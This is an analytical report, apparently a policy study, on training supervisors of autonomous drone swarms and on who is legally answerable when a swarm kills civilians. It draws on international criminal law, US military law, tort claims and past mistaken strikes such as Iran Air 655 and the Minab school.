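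Learning the controls is the most basic part of training. A supervisor has to know which mode the swarm is in, what each command will do, and how to stop one drone or all of them without searching a menu. The tactical director's order shows what can happen without that knowledge. Practice seems to make this easier. One OFFSET commander thought experience with the interface might have lowered the workload slightly by the end of the exercise, even though the swarm was still growing.

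A supervisor can work the controls perfectly and still not know when the software is likely to be wrong. For the 30-drone mission, supervisors should learn which lorries the software confuses with armoured vehicles, how it performs at dusk or in snow, and that agreement among 30 drones running the same program proves little. They would learn this better from real recordings of its mistakes than from a lecture on AI. The lessons go out of date whenever the software changes.

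Supervisors also need to practise refusing and aborting attacks. If every exercise ends with a successful strike, trainees learn that approval is the expected answer. Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on certifying crews and relied on what the Army's own board criticised as "rote drills". The US directive on weapon autonomy also requires operators to be certified, but the value of certification depends on the quality of the test. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that challenge a crew's judgement.

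A good exercise would include far more errors than real missions do. If the software misreads one vehicle in 100, a trainee who reviews 50 vehicles has a 61% chance of never seeing a mistake. Instructors could make one identification in five wrong and time how long the trainee takes to stop the attack. They would also have to count the correct attacks the trainee stopped, since someone who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. After training, supervisors need to know how rare errors are in service, or they may stop so many correct attacks that their commander removes their ability to intervene.

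Commanders need the same practice. A lieutenant who aborts an attack on what turns out to be an enemy vehicle will hesitate to abort the next one if the captain is furious. Hawley argues that command attitudes before the war reinforced the Patriot crews' faith in the system, and a few afternoons of simulator training are unlikely to outweigh such attitudes.

The evidence for all this is suggestive at best. The Patriot inquiries show what poor training contributed to, but Hawley's account of later tests suggests that adding new scenarios to an old course did not fix the problem. Measuring the benefit of training would take an experiment that gave similar crews different training and compared how many planted errors they stopped.

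### Time pressure in Ukraine

Ukraine has a lot of machine-generated target information and too few soldiers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, an AI system that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still confirm the targets and decide which to attack. The article warns that exhausted staff may end up "rubber-stamping" what the system proposes.

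Twelve thousand identifications a week is one every 50 seconds, which would overwhelm one person but not necessarily an organisation. At one minute each, the checks would take 200 hours a week, which three people could cover by working about 67 hours each. At ten minutes each, they would take 30 people working the same hours. Identifications also arrive in bursts during an attack, when the same people have other things to do. The article gives no figure for how often Ukrainian staff approve targets without looking, so rubber-stamping there is a plausible risk but not an established fact.

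Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each strike by some weapons, such as Octopus, an interceptor that destroys incoming Russian drones. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented, and an object flying with a wave of attack drones is much less likely to be carrying civilians than a lorry on a road. The case for skipping approval is therefore far weaker for a swarm that hunts vehicles.

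Ukraine's combat swarms have mostly been small enough to avoid the worst difficulties of supervising many drones at once. A team that flies three drones can look at every picture. Ukraine's cargo-drone operators fly each drone by hand in its final minutes, and can give each one their full attention in turn as long as the drones do not all arrive together.

Front-line units struggle to keep experienced operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. A new supervisor may know the controls but not the system's odd mistakes, which their predecessor had learned to expect. Written records of those mistakes would help, but units may not have time to keep them.

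### What training cannot fix

Practice cannot help a supervisor see what the drones did not record. If a red cross is on the far side of a vehicle, or the image is 12 pixels wide, an expert has the same picture as a beginner. A better crew would also have received no signal from the Tornado's transponder, although they might have waited.

Training also does little to keep supervisors alert through long stretches when nothing happens. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can stay alert under those conditions. Shorter shifts and a second supervisor would probably help more than another course, but they require the staff that automation was supposed to save.

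Organisations can also turn supervision into a formality. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt a system. An operator who had to answer a confirmation prompt every seven seconds would be in that position, and would still take most of the blame.

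At that pace, even a highly trained supervisor would be too late. If they spotted the burning lorry in five seconds and decided in two, the command would take effect after 12 seconds, and by then the swarm would have hit something else.

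## Who is legally answerable for unintended harm

A supervisor who reacts too late, the person who authorised the mission, the officials who approved and tested the drones, and the company that wrote the software may all have contributed to a wrong attack. The law has a different test for each of them. A criminal court must establish what the accused person knew and intended, but a state can be responsible because its forces broke a rule, even if no individual committed a crime.

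The law deals most clearly with people who deliberately misuse a swarm. Carelessness is mostly a matter for military courts. If everyone took proper care, the victims' families may have nobody to prosecute or sue.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a death if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that the court's appeal judges took those words to mean virtual certainty in the 2014 case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader.

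Two war crimes are most relevant to a mistaken swarm attack. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, for which a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant civilians to be the target. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander can therefore foresee some civilian deaths near a military target without committing either crime.

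An honest mistake usually defeats both charges. A commander who thinks a lorry is an armoured vehicle does not mean to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, but judges are unlikely to believe a commander who claims such a mistake after watching families climb into the lorry.

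### The dispute over recklessness

Many wrong attacks would fall between intention and honest mistake. Commanders are reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk of harming civilians without good reason. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Under Additional Protocol I, certain attacks on civilians are grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully". Spadaro cites the ICRC's commentary, in which "wilfully" includes recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. But Massingham and McKenzie conclude that the Rome Statute provides no criminal liability for recklessness.

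Some scholars want the ICC to accept recklessness as enough for a conviction. Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies "unless otherwise provided", so they can argue that the crime of attacking civilians has its own mental element, which judges should interpret in line with Additional Protocol I. The moral case is good, since a commander who knowingly takes reckless risks with civilian lives has done something much worse than misreading a map. But Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, which makes the wider reading hard to defend at the ICC. A national court that applies the Protocol's standard has more room to convict.

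The table applies these standards to a commander whose swarm attacks civilian lorries. The last column uses American military law to illustrate the lesser offences that armed forces can prosecute.

| The commander's state of mind | Rome Statute | Protocol I, on the ICRC's reading | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | War crime | War crime | Murder |
| Virtually certain that the swarm would attack civilians | Probably a war crime | War crime | Possibly murder |
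| Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Probably no crime | War crime | Possibly involuntary manslaughter |
| Should have known of the risk but did not | No crime | No crime | Dereliction of duty, possibly negligent homicide |
| Could not have known | No crime | No crime | No crime |

The ICC's jurisdiction is also limited. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey have not joined the court, although it can try their nationals for war crimes committed on the territory of a member state such as Ukraine.

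### The operator and the authorising commander

A commander who sends a swarm against a crowded market commits the crime directly, as if they had used artillery. The drones are the commander's weapon, so the prosecutor doesn't need a special theory about autonomy. It would be enough to prove that the commander knew the market was full of civilians and launched the swarm to hit them.

The evidence in a case against an operator would include what the screen showed, how long the operator had to react and whether the stop command worked. An operator who recognises a school bus and approves the strike anyway may be guilty of a war crime, but one who mistakes the bus for a troop carrier after three seconds with a blurred picture probably is not.

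Under Article 33, an operator who carries out a criminal order can use superior orders as a defence only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". An order to attack armoured vehicles in a defined area would not normally be manifestly unlawful, but an order to kill everyone in a village would be.

Investigators may struggle to prove any of this. In his Lieber Institute article on composition rules, Oktenli cites a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of the Swedish research institute SIPRI that identified four difficulties: unsettled law, unpredictable software, the large number of people involved, and a commander's limited ability to foresee what the system will do. Oktenli recommends tamper-evident records of when sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned to each identification, and whether its assessment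 changed before the attack. These records would help investigators reconstruct the decision, but could not establish whether the sensors' information was true.

Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* warns that a weapon's design or use can obstruct an investigation by preventing the state from finding out what happened. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft in the Geneva talks included requirements for traceability and explainability. Both would help a court, but even a complete explanation of the software's mistake would not prove that the commander expected it.

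### Superiors and command responsibility

A superior can be guilty of failing to control subordinates who commit war crimes. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and suppress breaches by the people under their command, and report them when necessary. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this a basis for criminal liability. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor must prove that:

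- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

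The prosecutor must prove that a civilian superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Proving only that the superior should have known is not enough.

Command responsibility does not cover swarm accidents, because it applies only when someone else has committed a crime. The phrase "should have known" extends liability to a superior who was merely inattentive, but there must still be a crime the superior should have known about. If an operator honestly misidentifies a lorry, there is no war crime for the superior to have prevented, however badly the superior ran the unit.

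#### Treating the swarm as a subordinate

Some lawyers would avoid this problem by treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Spadaro discusses a version by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who argue that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because the commander can direct it, confine it to an area or withdraw it from the battlefield. They also argue that the weapon need not have intent, as long as it carried out the physical part of the crime. They compare this to a soldier who commits an atrocity but has an excuse such as mental illness, where the superior may still be liable for failing to prevent it.

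Spadaro replies that commanders also direct and withdraw howitzers, which are not considered subordinates. A superior must be able to discipline subordinates or hand them over for prosecution, and neither is possible with a drone. She also rejects the comparison with a soldier who has an excuse, because such soldiers are exceptions among people who can normally form criminal intent, and no machine can form it.

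Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. This is useful evidence of how soldiers may talk about swarms, but it has no bearing on whether a swarm can commit a crime.

Spadaro's reading fits current law better. Treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate adds nothing against a commander who knowingly misuses a swarm, since that commander is already guilty as its user. The analogy would mainly help convict commanders who lacked criminal intent, and it would hide the fact that they were being punished for negligence. States could openly amend the Rome Statute to include negligence, but Spadaro doubts that they should, because she thinks this would conflict with the principle that nobody should be punished without fault.

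#### After the first mistake

Command responsibility is more useful once a fault is known. Suppose a swarm burns a civilian lorry on Monday because the software mistook a pipe on its roof for a gun barrel. Neither the operator nor the brigade commander could have expected this, so neither has committed a war crime. On Tuesday a report explains the fault to both of them. If they use the unchanged swarm on Wednesday on a road full of lorries carrying pipes, they can no longer claim that the mistake was unexpected.

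The operator may then have the knowledge required for a war crime, and the brigade commander may be liable for failing to prevent it. Spadaro says preventive measures can include training, reports on attacks and limits on where operators use a weapon. She adds that a superior might have to withdraw the system until someone reprogrammes it.

M. T. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for "meaningful human control", a term that campaigners and some states use for the role people should keep. That role would include investigating why a weapon did something unexpected. This gives the weapon's users a soldier's duty to investigate without treating the weapon as a soldier. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, so the duty would mean little unless they had engineers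 to consult.

### Lesser military offences

Military law can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. Under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty requires proof that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect. The offense doesn't require a death, so an operator who doesn't compare the settings files before launch could be guilty even if all 30 drones return.

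To prove negligent homicide, the prosecutor must show that the accused's failure to take reasonable care caused an unlawful death. Involuntary manslaughter by negligence requires worse carelessness, amounting to a culpable disregard for consequences that the accused could have foreseen. Killing in combat is often lawful, so a death during a mission doesn't in itself establish a homicide under either charge.

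These offences fit many swarm accidents better than war crimes do. A standard operating procedure creates definite duties, and a prosecutor can prove that someone ignored one without proving that they wanted to kill civilians. A more precise procedure therefore makes it easier to hold individuals accountable, which can give commanders a reason to keep procedures vague.

The accused's own armed force usually decides whether to bring such charges, and it may be reluctant to expose faults in its training or equipment. An American court martial also could not try the foreign company employee who wrote the faulty software.

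### Officials who approved or tested the weapon

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An official who approves a swarm in the belief that units will use it lawfully has no such purpose, whatever the swarm later does.

Military or ordinary criminal law is more likely to apply. A tester who reports 3,000 missions without a wrong attack but flew only 300 could be guilty of making a false official statement. An officer who waives a required test without authority may be guilty of dereliction of duty. A tester who ran a sound programme and never encountered the fault has probably committed no offence.

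States can also breach the law at this stage, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Oktenli thinks this review should include the swarm's composition rule, so the reviewer can identify where a human makes a judgment in each mode. With a signed review, investigators would know whom to question about the design, although approving a poor design is not in itself a crime.

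The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have had states consider responsibility across a weapon's life cycle. It also stated that states must ensure individual accountability for the use of autonomous weapons. But Turkey said in September 2026 that the elements finally agreed create no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

### The manufacturer

The ICC could try a programmer or an executive, but not a company. Spadaro lists several obstacles. The prosecutor must prove the person's intent, a causal link between their work and the crime, and a connection with an armed conflict. The law of armed conflict must also have applied at the relevant time, which is a problem if the programmer finished the work years before the war began.

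A person can sue for compensation without proving criminal intent. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family of a dead lorry driver would have to prove that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, failed to take that care and thereby caused the death. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove carelessness. Rethinking SLIC suggests that strict liability could be a way to hold a programmer or manufacturer liable. It also considers rules that divide liability among several defendants, but notes that they are untested where one contributor is a robot, which can never be liable.

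The family would still have to get past the protections for military suppliers. The American "government contractor defence" comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a US Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. The court held that a supplier escapes liability for a military design if:

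- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

This defence applies more easily to a hatch than to software that learns from images. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but for the swarm it may have specified only how often the software must recognise armoured vehicles, without knowing that the software treats long pipes as a sign of one. A court might decide that nobody had approved that part of the design.

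Even so, American courts can dismiss claims that arise from combat, and in 1992 a federal appeals court did so in a case whose defendants included makers of the Aegis air defence system. Secrecy is a further barrier, because a family needs the software and its training images to prove a defect. Turkey stated in Geneva that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

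Suppliers argue that the armed forces choose the specifications and decide how to use the product, and that fear of lawsuits would raise prices or drive companies away. This argument is fair when the harm comes from a commander's bad order, but much weaker when the company knew about a flaw and did not disclose it. The *Boyle* defence should not apply in that case either.

### The state

A claim against a state requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches its international obligations, but it does not require finding a guilty individual. Soldiers' conduct on a mission is attributable to their state, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Spadaro notes that failing to take the precautions required in an attack can make the state responsible, even though it is not an international crime.

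A responsible state owes reparation, which can include compensation. But Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so a state whose unit took all of them and still hit a civilian lorry can argue that it broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can still violate the ban on attacking civilians.

Victims also have trouble enforcing a valid claim. Their own government usually has to bring it, and may drop it in a peace settlement. If they sue in their own country's courts, the foreign state can often claim immunity. In 2012, the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity after Italian courts had allowed claims against it for crimes during the Second World War. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage in 2023 to record claims against Russia for the war in Ukraine, but the register doesn't pay them.

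### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim. In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" so that victims could receive money without first finding a war criminal. The paper describes autonomous weapons that sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that no individual can or should be criminally liable in such cases.

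Crootof's later proposal, *War Torts* (2022), covers armed conflict more generally. She observes that nobody is liable under international law for harm that is unintended and lawful, however badly civilians suffer. She therefore proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. If a swarm burned a lorry, the driver's family would have to prove the harm and its connection to the state's attack, but not that anybody had been careless. Criminal trials would continue separately.

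Crootof also expects the payments to encourage states to reduce harm. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $3 million and would prevent five civilian deaths. If the state has to pay $1 million for each death, the testing saves it $2 million. At $100,000 for each death, the payments would total only $500,000, so the testing would cost the state $2.5 million more than it saved. The incentive depends on how much a state must pay and whether the families can collect it.

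The idea of paying for collateral damage is older. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, opens with the maxim that "a right without a remedy is no right at all". But his title refers to "elective" conflict, and a rule that covered every war would be harder to defend. A country resisting invasion would owe money for lawful strikes on its own occupied towns, even if the invader refused to pay anything, and the country's supporters would find that very hard to accept.

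An enemy might also exploit the payments by hiding tanks among homes, which could raise the cost of attacking the tanks. The rules could make the enemy share that cost, but a tribunal would then have to work out who did what during a battle, which would bring back much of the difficulty that liability without fault was supposed to remove.

One part of Abraham's reply to Crootof in the *Virginia Journal of International Law Online* is headed "Adopting without adapting". Peacetime liability rules do transfer poorly to war in some respects. A factory that pays for accidents can install safer machines, buy insurance or close, but an army under attack can't stop fighting just because its insurance has become too expensive. An army also pays compensation with taxpayers' money, so the commander who took the risk may notice no difference.

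None of these objections justifies leaving the lorry driver's family to bear the cost alone. The biggest obstacle is political, since the states whose forces cause the most harm would have to agree to pay for it. A government could start with a fund for victims of its own swarms, without waiting for a treaty. It would then have to explain why it pays a family less when a shell hits their house by mistake than when a drone does.

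### The 30-drone mission in three versions

In each of these versions, the commander sends 30 drones against armoured vehicles and the swarm kills four civilians instead.

#### The enlarged box

Shortly before launch, the commander moves the eastern edge of the box to include a road. An intelligence officer warns that families are fleeing along it in old army lorries, which the software sometimes mistakes for armoured vehicles. The commander replies that the enemy might use the road too, and launches.

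The charge depends largely on what the warning contained. If the officer expected ten lorries with a 1% chance of misreading each, the chance of at least one error was 9.6%, assuming that errors on different lorries were independent. That is far below virtual certainty, so a war crimes conviction at the ICC is unlikely. If the officer expected 40 lorries with a 10% chance for each, the chance of at least one error was 98.5%. No court has set a percentage for virtual certainty, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue in that case that the officer knew the swarm would attack civilians.

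Even at 9.6%, a commander who enlarged the box without checking the road could be guilty of dereliction of duty and possibly a homicide offence. The state would probably have breached its duty to take feasible precautions. An operator who never heard the warning has a good defence. A superior who heard it and could have stopped the mission may also be derelict, but would bear command responsibility for a war crime only if the commander had committed one.

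#### The hidden defect

Suppose everyone follows the procedure. The area is small, scouts have checked the road, and the software passed reasonable tests. But none of the test images showed a lorry with a long pipe on its roof, and the swarm attacks one carrying a pipe-laying crew.

Nobody has committed a war crime, and nobody has neglected a duty that would support a lesser charge. The crew's families might try to sue the manufacturer for a defective product, but an American court could well dismiss the case. They could also claim against the state, which would reply that it had taken every feasible precaution, but under war torts it would have to pay anyway. If the unit learns about the defect and flies again without correcting it, its members can no longer argue in their defence that they could not have known.

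#### The expected deception

Two weeks earlier, units received a bulletin warning that the enemy was sending false satellite signals and that crews had to compare each drone's position with a landmark before arming the warheads. The crew skips this check, the signals shift the drones two kilometres east, and the drones attack farm machinery in a village.

The enemy's deception does not excuse the unit, because the order existed to guard against it. An operator who skipped the check may be guilty of dereliction and possibly negligent homicide. If the commander told the crew to skip it to save time, the commander is the more obvious defendant. If headquarters never passed on the bulletin, headquarters is at fault, and the crew may have done nothing wrong. None of them meant to attack civilians, so a war crimes charge would probably fail unless they knew that harm to civilians was virtually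 certain.

The state is likely to be responsible because its forces did not take a feasible precaution. Deceiving an enemy's navigation is usually lawful, and an army that wanted only to protect its own vehicles may not be answerable for where the drones went. If that army deliberately steered the drones into the village, it used them to attack civilians, and the people who planned this could be guilty of a war crime.

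| Possible bearer | Enlarged box | Hidden defect | Expected deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably not, if unaware of the warning | No | Yes, for dereliction, if he or she neglected the check |
| Authorising commander | Yes, for dereliction and possibly homicide; for a war crime if the swarm was virtually certain to attack civilians | No | Yes, for dereliction, if he or she cancelled the check or failed to enforce it |
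| Superiors | Possibly, if they knew of the warning and could have intervened | No, unless they ignore the defect afterwards | Yes, for dereliction, if they failed to pass on the bulletin |
| Officials who approved or tested the weapon | No, if they disclosed the error rate | No, if their tests were reasonable | No, if they disclosed the weakness |
| Manufacturer | Unlikely | Possibly in a civil claim, with serious legal barriers | Unlikely |
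| State using the swarm | Probably, for failing to take precautions | Disputed now; would pay under war torts | Probably, for failing to take precautions |
| Enemy | No | No | Yes, if it deliberately steered the drones at civilians |

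## Who was held to account after earlier mistaken strikes

Four mistaken strikes by US forces, none involving an autonomous swarm, suggest that victims can struggle to get redress even when people selected or approved the target. Investigators of these strikes had someone to question, which they might not have after a swarm's mistake.

| Strike | Deaths | Role of automation | Inquiry | Punishment | Payment |
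|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | Computer tracked the airliner correctly; crew misidentified it | US Central Command, published in part | None; one letter of censure, withdrawn | $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | At least 42 | Crewed gunship; crew overrode its aiming system | US Central Command, published in part | Administrative measures against 16 people | $6,000 for each death |
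| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Remotely piloted drone; people identified the target | Air Force inspector general, summary published | None | Offered, amount unpublished |
| Minab school, 2026 | More than 150 | AI-enabled software helped prepare targets | Pentagon, unpublished | None known by early December 2026 | None known |

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the plane.

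The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system that recorded its own data and its operators' actions. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the recordings showed that the airliner was climbing while one sailor kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain passed this on without looking at the altitude readout in front of him. Investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and one suggested explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of an attack misreads information that doesn't fit.

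The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's signal. The equipment that reads aircraft identification codes does not follow a moving target automatically, and the operator had set it to read the area around the airport. The equipment may have picked up a military plane on the ground.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause of the strike, because Aegis displayed the airliner with a fighter's symbol. The inquiry's findings only partly support this. A person identified the airliner as a fighter, though others treated that identification as settled once it was in the system. The crew also disregarded the system's correct altitude data, which is the opposite of automation bias.

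General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the unchecked reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors were not culpable and that Iran bore the main responsibility. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn, and no one received a lasting penalty. Rogers later received a medal for his period in command. Crowe also recommended changing the equipment to display altitude better.

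The United States told Iran within weeks that it would offer the families compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid an average of about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims covered, without admitting legal liability.

### Koohi v. United States

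Some of the victims' relatives sued the US government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. Both claims failed on appeal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the court, accepted that judges can review military decisions. But the government can be sued only where it has consented, and its consent excludes claims arising from combat "during time of war". He held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as war, although Congress had never declared it. The result would have been the same if the crew had deliberately shot down a civilian airliner for a military purpose.

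Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle, it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence among the many victims of a war, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for such errors.

The claim against the manufacturers failed because the court held that they owed no duty of care to people against whom the US military directed force in combat. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the Aegis design was defective. Under this ruling, the families of the pipe-laying crew in the hidden-defect case could lose even if they proved that the recognition software was faulty.

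The concern about caution in battle applies much less to a manufacturer than to a captain with less than a minute to decide, because a programmer has months and should be encouraged to take more care. The ruling also does not bind courts nationwide. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes significant disagreement among courts over how far the combat exclusion protects suppliers.

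### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its crew were looking for a different building, which they believed the Taliban held. US Central Command reported the following April that the crew had entered the right coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away from a suspected missile threat, and from its new position the aiming system pointed to an open field. The crew then searched for a building that matched the description they had heard, and chose the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

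Shortly before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a failed data link kept them from receiving it in flight. An independent monitor of the kind proposed for the 30-drone mission could have prevented this error if someone had loaded the list, since software can easily compare an aim point with listed sites.

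The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Central Command found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But nobody faced criminal charges, because they had not meant to attack a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one.

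The payment for each Afghan death was about a fortieth of the average payment for the Iranian victims of Flight 655. Iran had a case before an international court, while the Afghan families depended on what the US military chose to offer.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, American personnel watched a white Toyota drive around Kabul for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. A missile from an MQ-9 drone killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

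The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then reviewed the video and found that a child was visible two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting ambiguous information to an existing belief. He found no violation of the law, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

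The Pentagon did more to reform itself than to punish individuals. In August 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

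### The Minab school

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, most of them children. The strike is an important recent test of accountability when AI helps prepare the targets. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation and would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike.

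The findings are known publicly only through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The US military used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut hours of work to minutes, and no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

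Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. Palantir later added a tool to flag such intelligence.

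None of this reporting establishes that software independently chose the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Their account fits the later findings better than the headline suggests, because relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human error, even though the software made that error easier to make.

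In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission considered the conduct reckless rather than merely negligent. The finding does not bind any court, and judges disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The mission also described intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This explanation differs from the outdated database entry, although both could be true.

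Even less is publicly known about other AI-assisted strikes. After American attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes. There is no known published inquiry into the software's role in those strikes, or into any mistaken attack by an autonomous swarm.

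### What an inquiry into a swarm would need

Suppose drone 14 destroys a civilian lorry during the 30-drone mission. Its camera had put the chance of an armoured vehicle at 62%, below the 90% it needed to attack. Then drone 9 reported a tank at the same place, and the combined figure rose to 93%. Investigators who recovered only the final figure would look for a fault in the wrong drone. They would need several kinds of record:

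| Record | What it would help establish | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each drone's detections and decisions | How the probability changed before the attack | The sensor data may be false |
| Software version | Which other swarms have the same flaw | A version number does not prove what was running |
| Mission limits, as loaded | Whether the drone broke its limits or the limits were bad | The commander's reasons are not on the drone |
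| Messages between drones | That drone 9's report tipped the decision | Drones' clocks may disagree |
| Last human decision | What the operator saw, approved and could still stop | A click does not prove that anyone looked |

A tamper-evident log protects these records against later editing. Each entry carries a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes every code after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute all the codes, so a copy of the latest one has to be stored elsewhere. In *SwarMS* (2021), a design for sharing computation among mobile devices, a device compares its latest entry with those on other devices. If they match, no single device has altered the log. But an army that owns all 30 drones could still alter every copy. To prevent this, an outside body could hold the codes without seeing the pictures or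 messages.

The drones' software needs a separate check. *ERASMUS* (2017) proposes that each device measure its own state on a schedule. This suits swarms because earlier methods for checking groups of devices required the connections between them to stay almost unchanged. An inquiry needs a result for each drone, because a single result for the whole swarm would not show which drone was running an old version.

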